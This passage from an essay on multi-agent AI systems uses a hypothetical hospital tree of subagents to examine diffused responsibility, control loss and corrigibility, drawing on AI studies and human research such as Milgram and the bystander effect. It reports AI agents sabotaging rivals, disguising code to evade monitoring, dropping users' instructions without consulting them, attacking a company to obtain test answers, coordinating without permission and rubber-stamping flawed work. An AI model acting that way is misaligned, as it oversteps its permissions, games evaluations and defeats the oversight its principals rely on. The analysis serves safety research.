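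Across the consultancy tasks, the single agent's advantage in ethics was 2.92 points on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored 6.86 on average, but the advantage was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. Single agents that accepted the work also wrote less harmful plans, which is more informative than their higher refusal rate.

Human raters confirmed the direction of the result. They read 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them, and judged what would happen if a company carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the language models. Leaving out the refusals barely changed the human figures. But the raters were crowdworkers, and only one person rated each proposal, so we can't tell how much raters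 would have agreed.

### Lost limits and ignored objections

The transcripts suggest that teams lost sight of ethical limits as they divided the work. In one run of the news task, the coder responsible for the evaluation script received no instructions about misinformation and came up with a strategy that maximised it. This coder asked a second coder to approve the strategy. The second coder had written a more balanced ranking method, but it gave its approval without mentioning that the two conflicted.

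Another comparison shows how far the parts can diverge. The single agent ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

so a false article lost much of its score. The team's documentation also promised to minimise misinformation, but a different agent wrote the ranking code, which sorted articles by

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

with the highest first. In the team's top 50, 88 per cent of the articles were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for the single agent. The team's formula would make sense in a tool that sends suspicious articles to fact-checkers, so its author may simply have misunderstood what the list was for. No agent needed to prefer views to truth for this to happen. The single agent wasn't a model employee either, since the instructions had set a limit of 5 per cent.

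In the consultancy, some agents considered the whole problem and objected. Others, with narrow jobs such as financial projections, carried on with their part. Shen and colleagues saw these agents ignore emails that raised ethical concerns, or leave the objectors out of later conversations. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore heard mainly from colleagues who were willing to help. This selection within a team can occur even if no agent decides to suppress dissent, because an agent with work to finish naturally writes to those who will contribute.

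Agents also deferred to one another. When one proposed something unethical, others often added a warning or a compliance measure without changing the proposal itself. A single agent given the same request was more likely to change the plan. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' training to be helpful, which carried over to how they treated each other. Reviewers in the software team similarly tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own work. Whether they felt less responsible because others were involved is a separate question.

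How the agents were organised made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with between three and 16 agents in hierarchies, flat groups, random networks or arrangements around a central agent. Hierarchies and central agents slightly lowered both scores. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more, and even a few such agents made a team's proposals less ethical without a matching gain for business. In the software tasks, Opus 4.1 teams of two, four and eight agents scored about 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, compared with 0.95 for a single agent.

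Shen and colleagues also found that simple forms of review did not close the gap. This fits the transcripts, in which reviewers often contributed to the problem. A reviewer who knows only whether the code passes its tests can't protect the mission any better than the coder who wrote it.

### Where the gap shrinks

The gap depended heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after Opus 4.1 and had tested specifically for safety as an agent. They estimated how much the ethics score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when a team replaced a single agent:

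| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | No significant change in the gap |

In two of the three settings, the difference almost disappeared. In the third, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than its predecessor, but teams and single agents improved by about the same amount. Some Opus 4.5 teams still produced very unethical plans in two consultancy scenarios, about a car factory and an election. Shen and colleagues suspect that extra alignment training explains the improvement, but they couldn't test this directly. If they are right, dividing a task doesn't inevitably make a team less ethical, and better-aligned members can remove much of the problem.

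Anthropic's Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, so its score had little room to fall in teams. GPT-5-mini was much more effective alone, partly because its teams struggled to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that the gap exists in some realistic settings, and their data support that.

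The tasks were also designed to make business and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how often ordinary teams lose sight of their mission. In the software tasks, no program could fully meet both goals. Most single agents protected sepsis patients with a simple method that treated everyone by default, which a director with a limited budget could not use. The best response might have been to tell her that her two requirements conflicted and ask which mattered more.

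The consultancy results are also weaker evidence about a tree of corrigible subagents. The bank asked for higher profits, and the team did more of what it asked than the single agent did. The team neglected Anthropic's standard of behaviour, but meeting that standard is different from being open to correction by the client. The news task is a closer match, because the client had asked for a limit on misinformation and the team lost it. But Shen and colleagues did not select any of these agents for corrigibility. A corrigible coder that knew about the limit would have raised the conflict, but one that did not know about it could have written the same code.

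Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites the study to support the more general claim that groups often lack safety properties their members have, including corrigibility. For corrigibility, Anderson relies on *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), which proves that individually corrigible agents can become incorrigible together when they respond strategically to one another. This differs from a failure in which a limit is lost before it reaches a coder.

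### Three agents and one codebase

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) resembles Selznick's competing departments more closely. The researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared server and told each to rewrite the software on it in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

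The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as the rival version so that the rival's monitoring would ignore it. Many runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and other runs ended when all but one agent gave up.

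Some agents worked out that their rivals merely had different instructions. They apologised, removed their malicious code, agreed a truce and asked for a human to decide. This happened in 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. But the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability didn't simply make agents more peaceful.

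Copies of one model with no careers or budgets can therefore end up fighting like rival departments. It is enough that each has a subgoal and doesn't know why somebody keeps undoing its work. Anderson calls the agents' goals "slightly different", which is true of the wording, but only one of the three languages could win, and the agents had no common mission they could use to decide which one should. A competent root would not knowingly give its subagents such instructions, but it might do so by accident if it planned different parts of a large task at different times.

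The agents' behaviour was not corrigible either. A corrigible subagent that found its work undone would tell its overseer before disabling a colleague's account. Some of the peaceful endings also fell short of that standard. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions without consulting them. The agent using Rust had looked for rules that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. In a hospital, three subagents that settled a dispute this way would have replaced the director's decision with their own, and she might see only the agreed plan.

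### Sending the mission down with the task

The obvious remedy is to include the mission and its limits in every subtask. The root had asked the scheduling subagent which timetable would shorten the waits. It could write this instead:

> The director wants shorter waits without harm to patients. Propose a timetable that serves this aim. Do not delay anyone whose condition gets worse with waiting. If you cannot tell who that is, ask before you answer.

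Christiano's advice about toast follows the same idea. In the news task, the coder that received no instructions about misinformation might have behaved differently if its ticket had included one sentence about it. Shen and colleagues' results make this plausible but don't establish it. A single agent that had read the whole request was more likely to respect its limits, but a single agent also remembers its earlier decisions and doesn't have to persuade anyone else. The limit has to reach reviewers too, or they will keep approving work that passes the wrong tests.

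Sending a 50-word note about the mission to each of the hospital's 340 subagents takes only 17,000 words in total, but the note leaves out which patients get worse. Sending each subagent 40,000 words of medical records as well would add 13.6 million words, and most of the subagents would need hardly any of them. Anthropic points out that for AI agents, passing on context takes about as many resources as acting on it. Beyond a certain point, the root would do better not to divide the task.

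Longer inputs also bring back the danger that led Christiano to divide tasks so finely. The director wrote the mission and can check it, but the medical records contain letters from hundreds of people she has never met. Suppose one letter in a thousand contains something that would mislead a subagent, by accident or design. A subagent that reads n letters meets at least one of these with probability

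1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 0.5 per cent for five letters and nearly 10 per cent for a hundred. Splitting the letters among more subagents limits how much of the plan each misleading letter can affect, but doesn't remove the misleading letters.

The root can avoid sending everything by letting subagents request what they need. The scheduling subagent could send five names to a subagent with access to the medical records and ask which patients should not wait. This keeps most of the letters away from the scheduling subagent, but it depends on the agents combining their separate facts correctly. Anthropic tested a related skill by dividing facts among groups of four agents, which had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and individual agents held the decisive evidence. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups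 of other models between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

Those groups had to recognise for themselves which of their facts mattered. The scheduling subagent has an easier job, because it can work out what to ask about from the director's limit. But nothing would prompt it to ask about a harm she had not thought to mention, such as moving a patient's appointment to a morning when nobody can bring him in.

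## When everyone assumes someone else is responsible

Suppose three of the hospital's subagents learn that the new timetable schedules an elderly patient's scan for the morning, when nobody can bring him in. Each has other work to finish and assumes that one of the others will tell the root. None of them does, and the patient misses his scan. When the director asks who was responsible, each subagent can truthfully answer that the other two had the same information.

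Diffused responsibility is the weakening or loss of responsibility for an outcome when many people contribute to it. The term covers a moral problem, where nobody can fairly be blamed for what the group did, and a behavioural one, where each person does less because others are present. Either can occur without the other. A committee may share the blame for a bad decision even though every member worked hard on it, and swimmers may all hesitate to rescue someone even though the rota shows which lifeguard was on duty.

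### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He thought the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

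In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson examines the excuses officials give, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in organisations, where people are easy to replace. But if it excuses one official, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. To be responsible, an executive who sets impossible deadlines need only have foreseen that her staff would probably skip some safety checks, not which ones.

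The excuse about replacements fits subagents even better than officials, because a subagent's replacement may be an exact copy. It is also easier to keep a subagent from knowing what its work is for. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. The hackers were plainly to blame. Nobody in the hospital's tree hides the purpose of the work, but a subagent near the bottom may know as little about it as those agents did.

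The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of it. The timetable that put complicated patients last is a case of fragmentation. The scheduling subagent chose the order, the root agent chose the average wait as its measure, and the director did not specify which patients must not wait. Each is responsible for a part, but the harm came from the combination.

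Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, try to make the sums add up. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten overfish. Each expects that ten others will do it anyway, so each overfishes, and the fish die. Since no fisherman could have changed the result alone, each is almost blameless by the usual test, although the group clearly is not. Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to ask what the group could have done together. In simplified form,

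group blame = (p₁ − p₂) × (1 − c/K)

where p₁ is the chance of the bad outcome as things were, p₂ is the chance if the group had coordinated, c is the extra cost of coordinating, and K sets how much that cost counts as an excuse. Suppose a catch limit would have cut the chance from 100 to 10 per cent, and agreeing on one would have cost a tenth of K. The group's blame is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. To divide it, they use the Shapley value, which averages what each member adds to the total over every order in which the group could assemble. Identical fishermen get identical shares, 0.0081 each.

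The shares now add up to the group's blame, but a share of 0.0081 is unlikely to make anyone feel responsible. For subagents, the calculation can instead help a developer decide which one to retrain. This is the credit-assignment problem that Wentworth thought was the real difficulty, and the Shapley value is one answer to it.

### Bystanders to an emergency

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic test of the behavioural effect. Each of 72 New York University students sat alone in a small room and took turns talking over an intercom about the problems of college life. All the other voices were recordings, and only one microphone worked at a time. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and in his second turn he began to choke and beg for help. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report it.

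| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Students who reported it before his voice cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one of such a group would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula that Darley and Latané give for imaginary groups. If each of n bystanders acts with probability P, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. By the end of the seizure, the victim was about as likely to get help from five bystanders as from one, but the five were slower. After 45 seconds, a single bystander would have helped him about half the time, while a group of five would never have helped him.

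Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to help. The students also said that the presence of others had not affected them, but the figures suggest otherwise. If agents were similarly unaware of the effect, a developer could not find it by asking them.

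Darley and Latané suggested three reasons why bystanders fail to act. Bystanders share the responsibility, they share any blame, and they may assume that somebody is already helping, so that a second rescuer would be useless or in the way. Fear of blame is a private interest, which corrigible subagents lack. But a subagent can assume that another is already acting simply because it doesn't know what the others have done. The three subagents that knew about the elderly patient could each have made this assumption with the best intentions, since a helpful agent has some reason not to repeat a message it thinks its overseer has already received.

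*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) later confirmed the effect by combining 105 results from more than 7,700 people. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, but by less in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them faster. The British Psychological Society reported an earlier experiment by Fischer in which a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6 per cent of those who had company. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

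On real streets, victims usually get help. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim in 90.9 per cent of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds by about a tenth. This is compatible with the laboratory result, because most individuals did nothing. On average, about 16 people were present and fewer than four stepped in. But people on a street can see whether anyone else has acted, which the students on the intercom could not. Subagents that report separately to a root can't see this either, unless the designer lets them read one another's messages.

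### Passing on an order

A subagent in the middle of a tree passes instructions down and results up, but neither sets the mission nor does the final work. In the hospital's tree, 84 of the 340 subagents are in this position. The most relevant evidence about people in similar positions comes from research on obedience.

Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to punish another person's wrong answers with stronger and stronger electric shocks. The victim was an actor and the shocks weren't real. In the version that Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, published first, 26 of 40 participants went on to the highest shock. He ran more than twenty variations, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results. These six bear on responsibility:

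| Variation | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version, with the victim crying out in the next room | 25 of 40 |
| A peer gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two peers urge the participant to continue | 29 of 40 |
| Two peers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| The participant chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

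In Milgram's obedience experiments, nearly all participants were willing to help when someone else pressed the switch. Almost none chose the highest shock when the level was left to them. Each variation had only 20 or 40 participants, and researchers who later studied Milgram's archive found troubling differences between his published method and what happened in the laboratory. But when Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 variations together, acting through another person was still one of eight factors that reliably affected obedience.

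In a 1974 study in Australia, the psychologists Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann compared participants who passed on an order to give a shock with participants who carried it out. Those who only passed it on continued to the end about twice as often.

Milgram proposed that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they feel responsible to the authority but not for what it tells them to do. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reviews a rival explanation, that participants trusted the experimenter as an expert who said the shocks were painful but not dangerous. Blass showed students a film of an obedient participant and had them rank six possible reasons for his behaviour. The experimenter's expertise and his right to give orders received similar average ranks, 2.31 and 2.40. The students were guessing from a film thirty years later, so their ranking cannot settle why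 the participants obeyed. Milgram eventually accepted that his experimenter had both kinds of authority.

It matters for a tree which of these explanations is right. Corrigible subagents are supposed to tell their overseers about harm, so they should not behave like people in an agentic state who keep their doubts to themselves. Trust in an expert is harder to remove, because the node above usually knows more. A middle node that receives a strange instruction may reasonably assume that the root has seen the medical records. If the root also assumes that the middle node would have objected to anything dangerous, each is relying on a check the other hasn't made.

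The director is part of this chain too. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues reported experiments in which people could earn more by overstating the result of a die roll. People cheated more when a machine reported for them, especially when they could give it a general goal, such as making money, without telling it to lie. A director who asks only for a lower average wait may similarly feel less responsible for what her tree does to achieve it, even if all its agents are corrigible.

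### The volunteer's dilemma

A bystander may also stay put because helping costs something. In the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, N people each gain b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts pays c, which is less than b. Nobody knows what the others will do. If everyone waits with the same probability q, that probability settles where acting and waiting are worth the same:

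b − c = b(1 − qᴺ⁻¹)

The left side is the certain benefit of acting, less its cost. The right side is the benefit of waiting, which arrives only if one of the other N − 1 people acts. Solving for q and raising it to the power N gives the chance that nobody acts:

qᴺ = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose the burden of acting is a quarter of the benefit. In a pair, each person acts 75 per cent of the time, and both fail to act about 6 per cent of the time. In a group of ten, each person acts only 14 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 21 per cent. The larger group does worse here, whereas in Darley and Latané's figures it eventually did about as well as the smaller one.

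This result depends on acting having a private cost, c. Each person weighs the full cost of acting against only her own share of the benefit, and would rather somebody else acted. If c is zero, everyone acts. A corrigible subagent has no free time to lose or embarrassment to fear, so the dilemma in its usual form doesn't apply to it.

A milder version can arise when the subagents all want to save the director's time, as they should, because duplicate messages take it up. If ten identical subagents cannot coordinate, and all of them count the same benefit and the same burden from each message, their best common rule follows the same formula. But a message is a very small burden compared with a missed scan. If the ratio is one to a thousand, all ten will stay silent only about once in 2,000 cases. Subagents that judged this ratio correctly would send plenty of duplicates, and if the root complained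 about them, it would teach its subagents to stay quiet.

### Two reviewers

Responsibility can also weaken without the individual losing anything. Suppose the root has a reviewer that catches 80 per cent of the errors in a plan, and adds a second that catches the same share.

| Arrangement | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% |
| Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent | 1 − 0.2² = 96% |
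| Two identical copies with the same blind spots | 80% |
| Two independent reviewers who each relax to 50% | 1 − 0.5² = 75% |

A second reviewer is worth having only if it notices different things from the first and both keep making an effort. Two independent reviewers can each be a little less careful, but if each catches fewer than about 55 per cent of the errors, together they catch fewer than one careful reviewer would alone.

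A selfless reviewer might relax because its attention is limited and it wants to use it well. If it believes its colleague is checking the drug doses, it will sensibly check the appointment times instead. The plan suffers only if the colleague makes the opposite assumption and also checks the appointment times, so that nobody checks the doses. Training can have a similar effect, even if neither reviewer wants to avoid work. When a developer scores the pair by the errors that get past both, catching one more error improves the score only if the partner would have missed it, which happens one time in five. If the developer also penalises long reviews, skimming may score better than reading. The deferential reviewers in Shen and colleagues' software teams may have learned their habits in a similar way, though the study didn't test for this.

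The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in 2004 that extra guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure. The guards may share a weakness, they may slacken because others are on duty, and their presence may encourage managers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The third problem could arise in the hospital even if its reviewers were not at fault. Suppose the director used to read every plan and caught half of the errors the first reviewer missed, so together they caught 90 per cent. She then adds a second reviewer, feels safe and stops reading. If the new reviewer is a copy of the first, the share of errors caught falls to 80 per cent.

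The obvious remedy for shared blind spots is to use different models, and Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch. Bureaucracies already have some of this variety. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, draw on research suggesting that public services stay stable partly because officials differ in their moral outlook and correct one another. One clerk may blow the whistle on something her colleagues accept. Replacing officials with machines that all have the same dispositions could remove this protection, even if each machine behaved better than the average clerk.

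### Agents that follow one another

When many copies of a model agree, the number of copies adds little evidence, but it can change what they agree on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations of agents that had to settle on one of two words. Agents met in random pairs and each chose a word, and both won points if the words matched. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings. To study large populations, the researchers measured how a language model responded to every possible memory, then used those measurements to simulate the agents.

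For one pair of words, three GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word 60 per cent of the time, ten agents 72 per cent, a hundred 98 per cent and a thousand 100 per cent. But with another pair, agents based on a Llama model preferred one word when they started alone, while populations of six or more tended to converge on the other. No agent chose this outcome or could have foreseen it, so it comes close to a responsibility void.

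Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean this gap between individual and collective preferences, not a departure from human values. Their agents used older models, played a very simple game and had no overseer. The experiment concerns conformity rather than neglect. Its lesson for a tree of subagents is that testing a team of three may teach a developer little about a team of three hundred.

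In a 2026 incident, AI agents used one another's conduct as a justification. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers described how agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked a real company, Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to their test. According to Anderson, the agents found one another through a channel OpenAI had not intended and began to call themselves a "swarm". In its recorded reasoning, one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. OpenAI believes the agents deferred to other agents in large part because they had been trained to work as subagents under an orchestrator.

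It is unclear how much the group changed its members' behaviour. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the channel unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so its peers' example may only have given it an excuse for what it was doing anyway. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring and used models with weakened refusals, and outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote in late August. Nobody had selected these agents for corrigibility, and no evidence had emerged that any of them tried to report or stop the attack. This apparent lack of dissent may matter more than the bad example. In Milgram's laboratory, two peers who urged obedience made little difference, while two who refused changed almost everyone's behaviour.

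Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers cases where the agents around it, including copies of itself, drift towards something harmful or contrary to what the people they work for want. Claude should refuse to go along with them and should bring the matter to a human where it can. Under the constitution, Claude also remains responsible for its own conduct when it is part of a larger system. This is the right instruction for the problem, but training may not fully instil it. Anderson reports that instances of Claude Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission across separate test runs, though less seriously than OpenAI's agents.

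The instruction also shows why a subagent needs to know exactly who its overseer is. An agent that has learned to defer to others in general might accept correction from any colleague that sounds confident, and a tree of such agents could change direction without any instruction from the director.

### What a complete log can restore

After a disaster in a hospital staffed by people, investigators may never discover who knew what. The director's tree can record every message, so she can confirm that three subagents had the information about the elderly patient and none passed it to the root. She can also run the task again with one thing changed, which no ordinary inquiry can do. If the patient gets a better appointment whenever the records subagent passes the information on, its failure to do so was a cause of the harm. The same test would show that the other two subagents' failures were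 also causes.

This is valuable, but it happens after the patient has missed his scan. It also isn't yet accountability, which requires someone to question those involved, judge their answers and impose consequences if necessary. Thompson gives the example of the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which interviewed hundreds of people, read thousands of documents and published 567 pages, yet deliberately declined to judge any individual. One of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this made the report a poorer guide for later officials.

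Schmitz and Bryson doubt that accountability could ever rest with the subagents. Penalties work on people because people reliably mind losing money, status or freedom, but a developer can edit or delete whatever an AI system has learned about penalties. They call an arrangement an "ethics sink" when responsibility disappears because people wrongly assign it to a machine. They think these sinks result from design choices and are not an inevitable result of using AI. They also argue that a digital system is not guaranteed to produce the necessary records or protect them from alteration.

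Penalties don't work on subagents, but this matters less if the subagents are corrigible, because the director can correct them without threatening them. Responsibility then falls on her, though, and she may be unable to bear it. Schmitz and Bryson repeat a warning about "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they had no real power to control. A director who signs a plan containing the equivalent of 341 people's work could easily become one.

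Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) prove in *The Accountability Horizon* that under some conditions there is no fair way to assign responsibility to individuals. A fair assignment, as they define it, holds agents responsible only for outcomes they helped to cause, gives nobody more responsibility than they could have foreseen, gives at least one agent a meaningful share, and has shares that add up to the whole. In their model, these requirements conflict once the AI agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence each other in a loop. Better logs don't help, because nobody could have foreseen parts of the outcome, and responsibility for those parts must still be assigned.

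The theorem may not cover the hospital's tree, though. It measures autonomy as the independence of an agent's beliefs from its supervisor's, multiplied by how often the agent acts in ways she would not approve. Corrigible subagents may know many things the director doesn't, but they should seldom act in ways she would not approve, so the product should stay low. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that a fair assignment is possible below the threshold. One could also reject the second requirement and hold a director responsible for choosing to run a tree whose results she could not foresee.

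Thompson's own solution is close to that. He would make particular people responsible in advance for the organisation's design, with a duty to look for faults in its structure and get them repaired. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. These overseers must be independent of the people they watch but also know the organisation well. He admits that these requirements conflict, because the best information often comes from friends on the inside.

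The hospital could apply the same idea inside its tree. The director could name one subagent to receive every concern about patients' access to appointments and tell the others to report to it even if they think another already has. The subagent could merge the duplicates, so they would take up none of the director's time. The director would also have told it that the job was its alone, putting it in the position of the student who believed she was the only one listening. But if it overlooked a concern, nobody else would be looking, and a backup copy of the same model would probably overlook it too.

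## Losses and distortions between levels of a hierarchy

The hospital's director has told her subagents to send one colleague every concern about access, but most of them never hear from her directly. She writes to four subagents, each of those writes to four more, and so on down to the 256 at the bottom. By the time her instruction reaches any of those 256, three intermediaries have reworded it. Even if each agent in a chain handed the whole task to the next without dividing it, the last one might receive a different task from the one the director set.

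### Orders on the way down

In the early twentieth century the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people copy a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy. After eighteen copies the drawing was recognisably a cat. He also passed stories and arguments along chains of people. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some conclusions were reversed, yet people often thought they had kept everything important.

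The economist Oliver Williamson used these experiments to explain why firms can't grow for ever. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), he defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. The rest is control loss. If a share a of the intention survives each level, the share that survives n levels is

aⁿ

With a = 0.9, five levels below the top leave 59 per cent. The hospital's four leave 66 per cent.

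*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes a passage in which Williamson adds that control loss would occur even if subordinates had the same objectives as their superiors. Differing objectives would only make it worse. Williamson's model is therefore an exception to Wei Dai's argument that economic models of the firm all depend on conflicting interests, and it applies to corrigible subagents without adjustment.

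Other writers of the period mixed the two causes. Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the American Foreign Service, described "whispering down the lane" in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). According to Econlib, an economics website, he thought errors would grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and would also grow with the complexity of the message. Downs put more weight on motives in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), a short summary of the theory in his later book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He argued that officials interpret orders to suit themselves, their section or a policy they hold sacred, so after enough levels, the people at the bottom may be doing things largely unrelated to what the top wanted.

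*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Williamson's formula to AI agents and calculates that a 3 per cent loss at each hand-off compounds to 14.1 per cent over five hand-offs and 26.3 per cent over ten. The 3 per cent figure is an assumption, and the formula itself rests on two others.

One assumption is that the losses are independent, so that each level loses a share of whatever reaches it. This may not hold for copies of one model, because they share blind spots. If every copy drops the same tenth of an instruction, such as anything about patients' transport, the first hand-off loses that tenth and later ones lose nothing more. Shared blind spots make identical reviewers useless, but here they would limit the total loss.

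The formula also assumes that nobody repairs a loss. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could shrink errors, so organisations could grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend the assumption by replying that no copy can be more faithful than what it was copied from. They are right about Bartlett's owl, because each person saw only the previous drawing. But a nurse who reads an order for ten times the usual dose will telephone the doctor. She can repair the order because she knows the usual dose, which isn't in the message.

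A designer could also make the tree flatter. If every overseer had 18 subagents instead of four, two levels would hold 342 of them, and 81 per cent of the director's intention would survive instead of 66. But each overseer would have less time for each subagent, so more of the intention might be lost at each hand-off. If the share that survived a hand-off fell from 90 to 81 per cent, the flat tree would preserve no more of the intention than the deep one.

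### Reports on the way up

Information also has to travel from the bottom of an organisation to the top. In 1966 the economist Kenneth Boulding remarked that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation is, the more likely its leaders are to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

Ambition is one reason that information gets distorted between levels. Downs's theory assumes that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. Some are "climbers", who want promotion, and others are "conservers", who want to keep what they have. Both distort what they report, and Downs thought that these distortions often accumulate instead of cancelling out. Leaders then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Mises Wire, a site that promotes free-market economics, attributes a similar point to Tullock, that officials rise by telling their superiors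 what they want to hear.

Corrigible subagents don't distort reports to win promotion, as employees may, but training that rewarded agreeable reports could give them the same habit. Summarising can also distort information, even when nobody has a motive to mislead. Econlib describes a team that summarises its opinion for a manager, who summarises it again for a vice-president, who may then base her decision on a misunderstanding. Asking for clarification is slow because her question has to go back down through the same people.

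Suppose each of the 256 subagents at the bottom of the hospital's tree writes one page, and each overseer condenses four pages into one. The director receives four pages, a sixty-fourth of what the bottom wrote. She needs the summaries because she couldn't have read all 256 pages, but an important fact reaches her only if three overseers in a row recognise its importance. If each does so nine times in ten, she misses more than a quarter of the important facts.

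Summaries can also make a plan look safer than it is by leaving out uncertainty. An overseer receives four findings, each 90 per cent likely to be right, and writes a plan that needs all of them. If the errors are independent, the plan is only 66 per cent likely to be sound. If the next overseer combines four such plans and needs all of them to work, the result is 19 per cent likely to be sound. All 16 findings included the word "probably", and the overseers left it out because each finding was likely to be right on its own, not because they wanted to flatter anyone.

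Losses going up and down the hierarchy may reinforce each other. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a boss and a worker who are both completely honest. The boss can ask good questions only if she knows roughly what is going on, so a slightly wrong picture leads to slightly worse questions, worse answers and worse orders. In eight of ten runs, each covering 100 decisions, control collapsed suddenly, permanently and at an unpredictable moment.

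The collapse of control in this model is less alarming than it looks, because it depends on an assumption about poor questions. In an earlier version, the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of the boss's questions, and control varied but never collapsed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn found that unrealistic, so they changed the equation to make poor questions do disproportionate harm. They had some support for the change from Bartlett's experiments, and they acknowledge that the model proves nothing, but it does describe a way that control could collapse even when the agents are honest.

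Downs thought leaders needed duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle of the hierarchy, even if these looked inefficient, because otherwise they could not tell how distorted the official reports were. The hospital's director could, for example, read 20 of the 256 original pages, chosen at random. She would have an 88 per cent chance of finding a fault that affected a tenth of the pages, but only an 8 per cent chance of finding one that appeared on a single page.

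### Christiano's basin of attraction

Williamson and Downs both expected errors to build up, but Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* gives a reason to expect the opposite in a tree of corrigible agents.

Most agents, if they could build or instruct other agents, would want those agents to share their preferences. If such an agent were slightly wrong about what the director wants, it would pass the mistake on as something to preserve, and the next agent might add another. A corrigible agent would instead want its successors to share the director's preferences. It may not know exactly what those are, but it knows the director would want its understanding of them to improve. So it wants its errors found, and it tries to build successors that make fewer.

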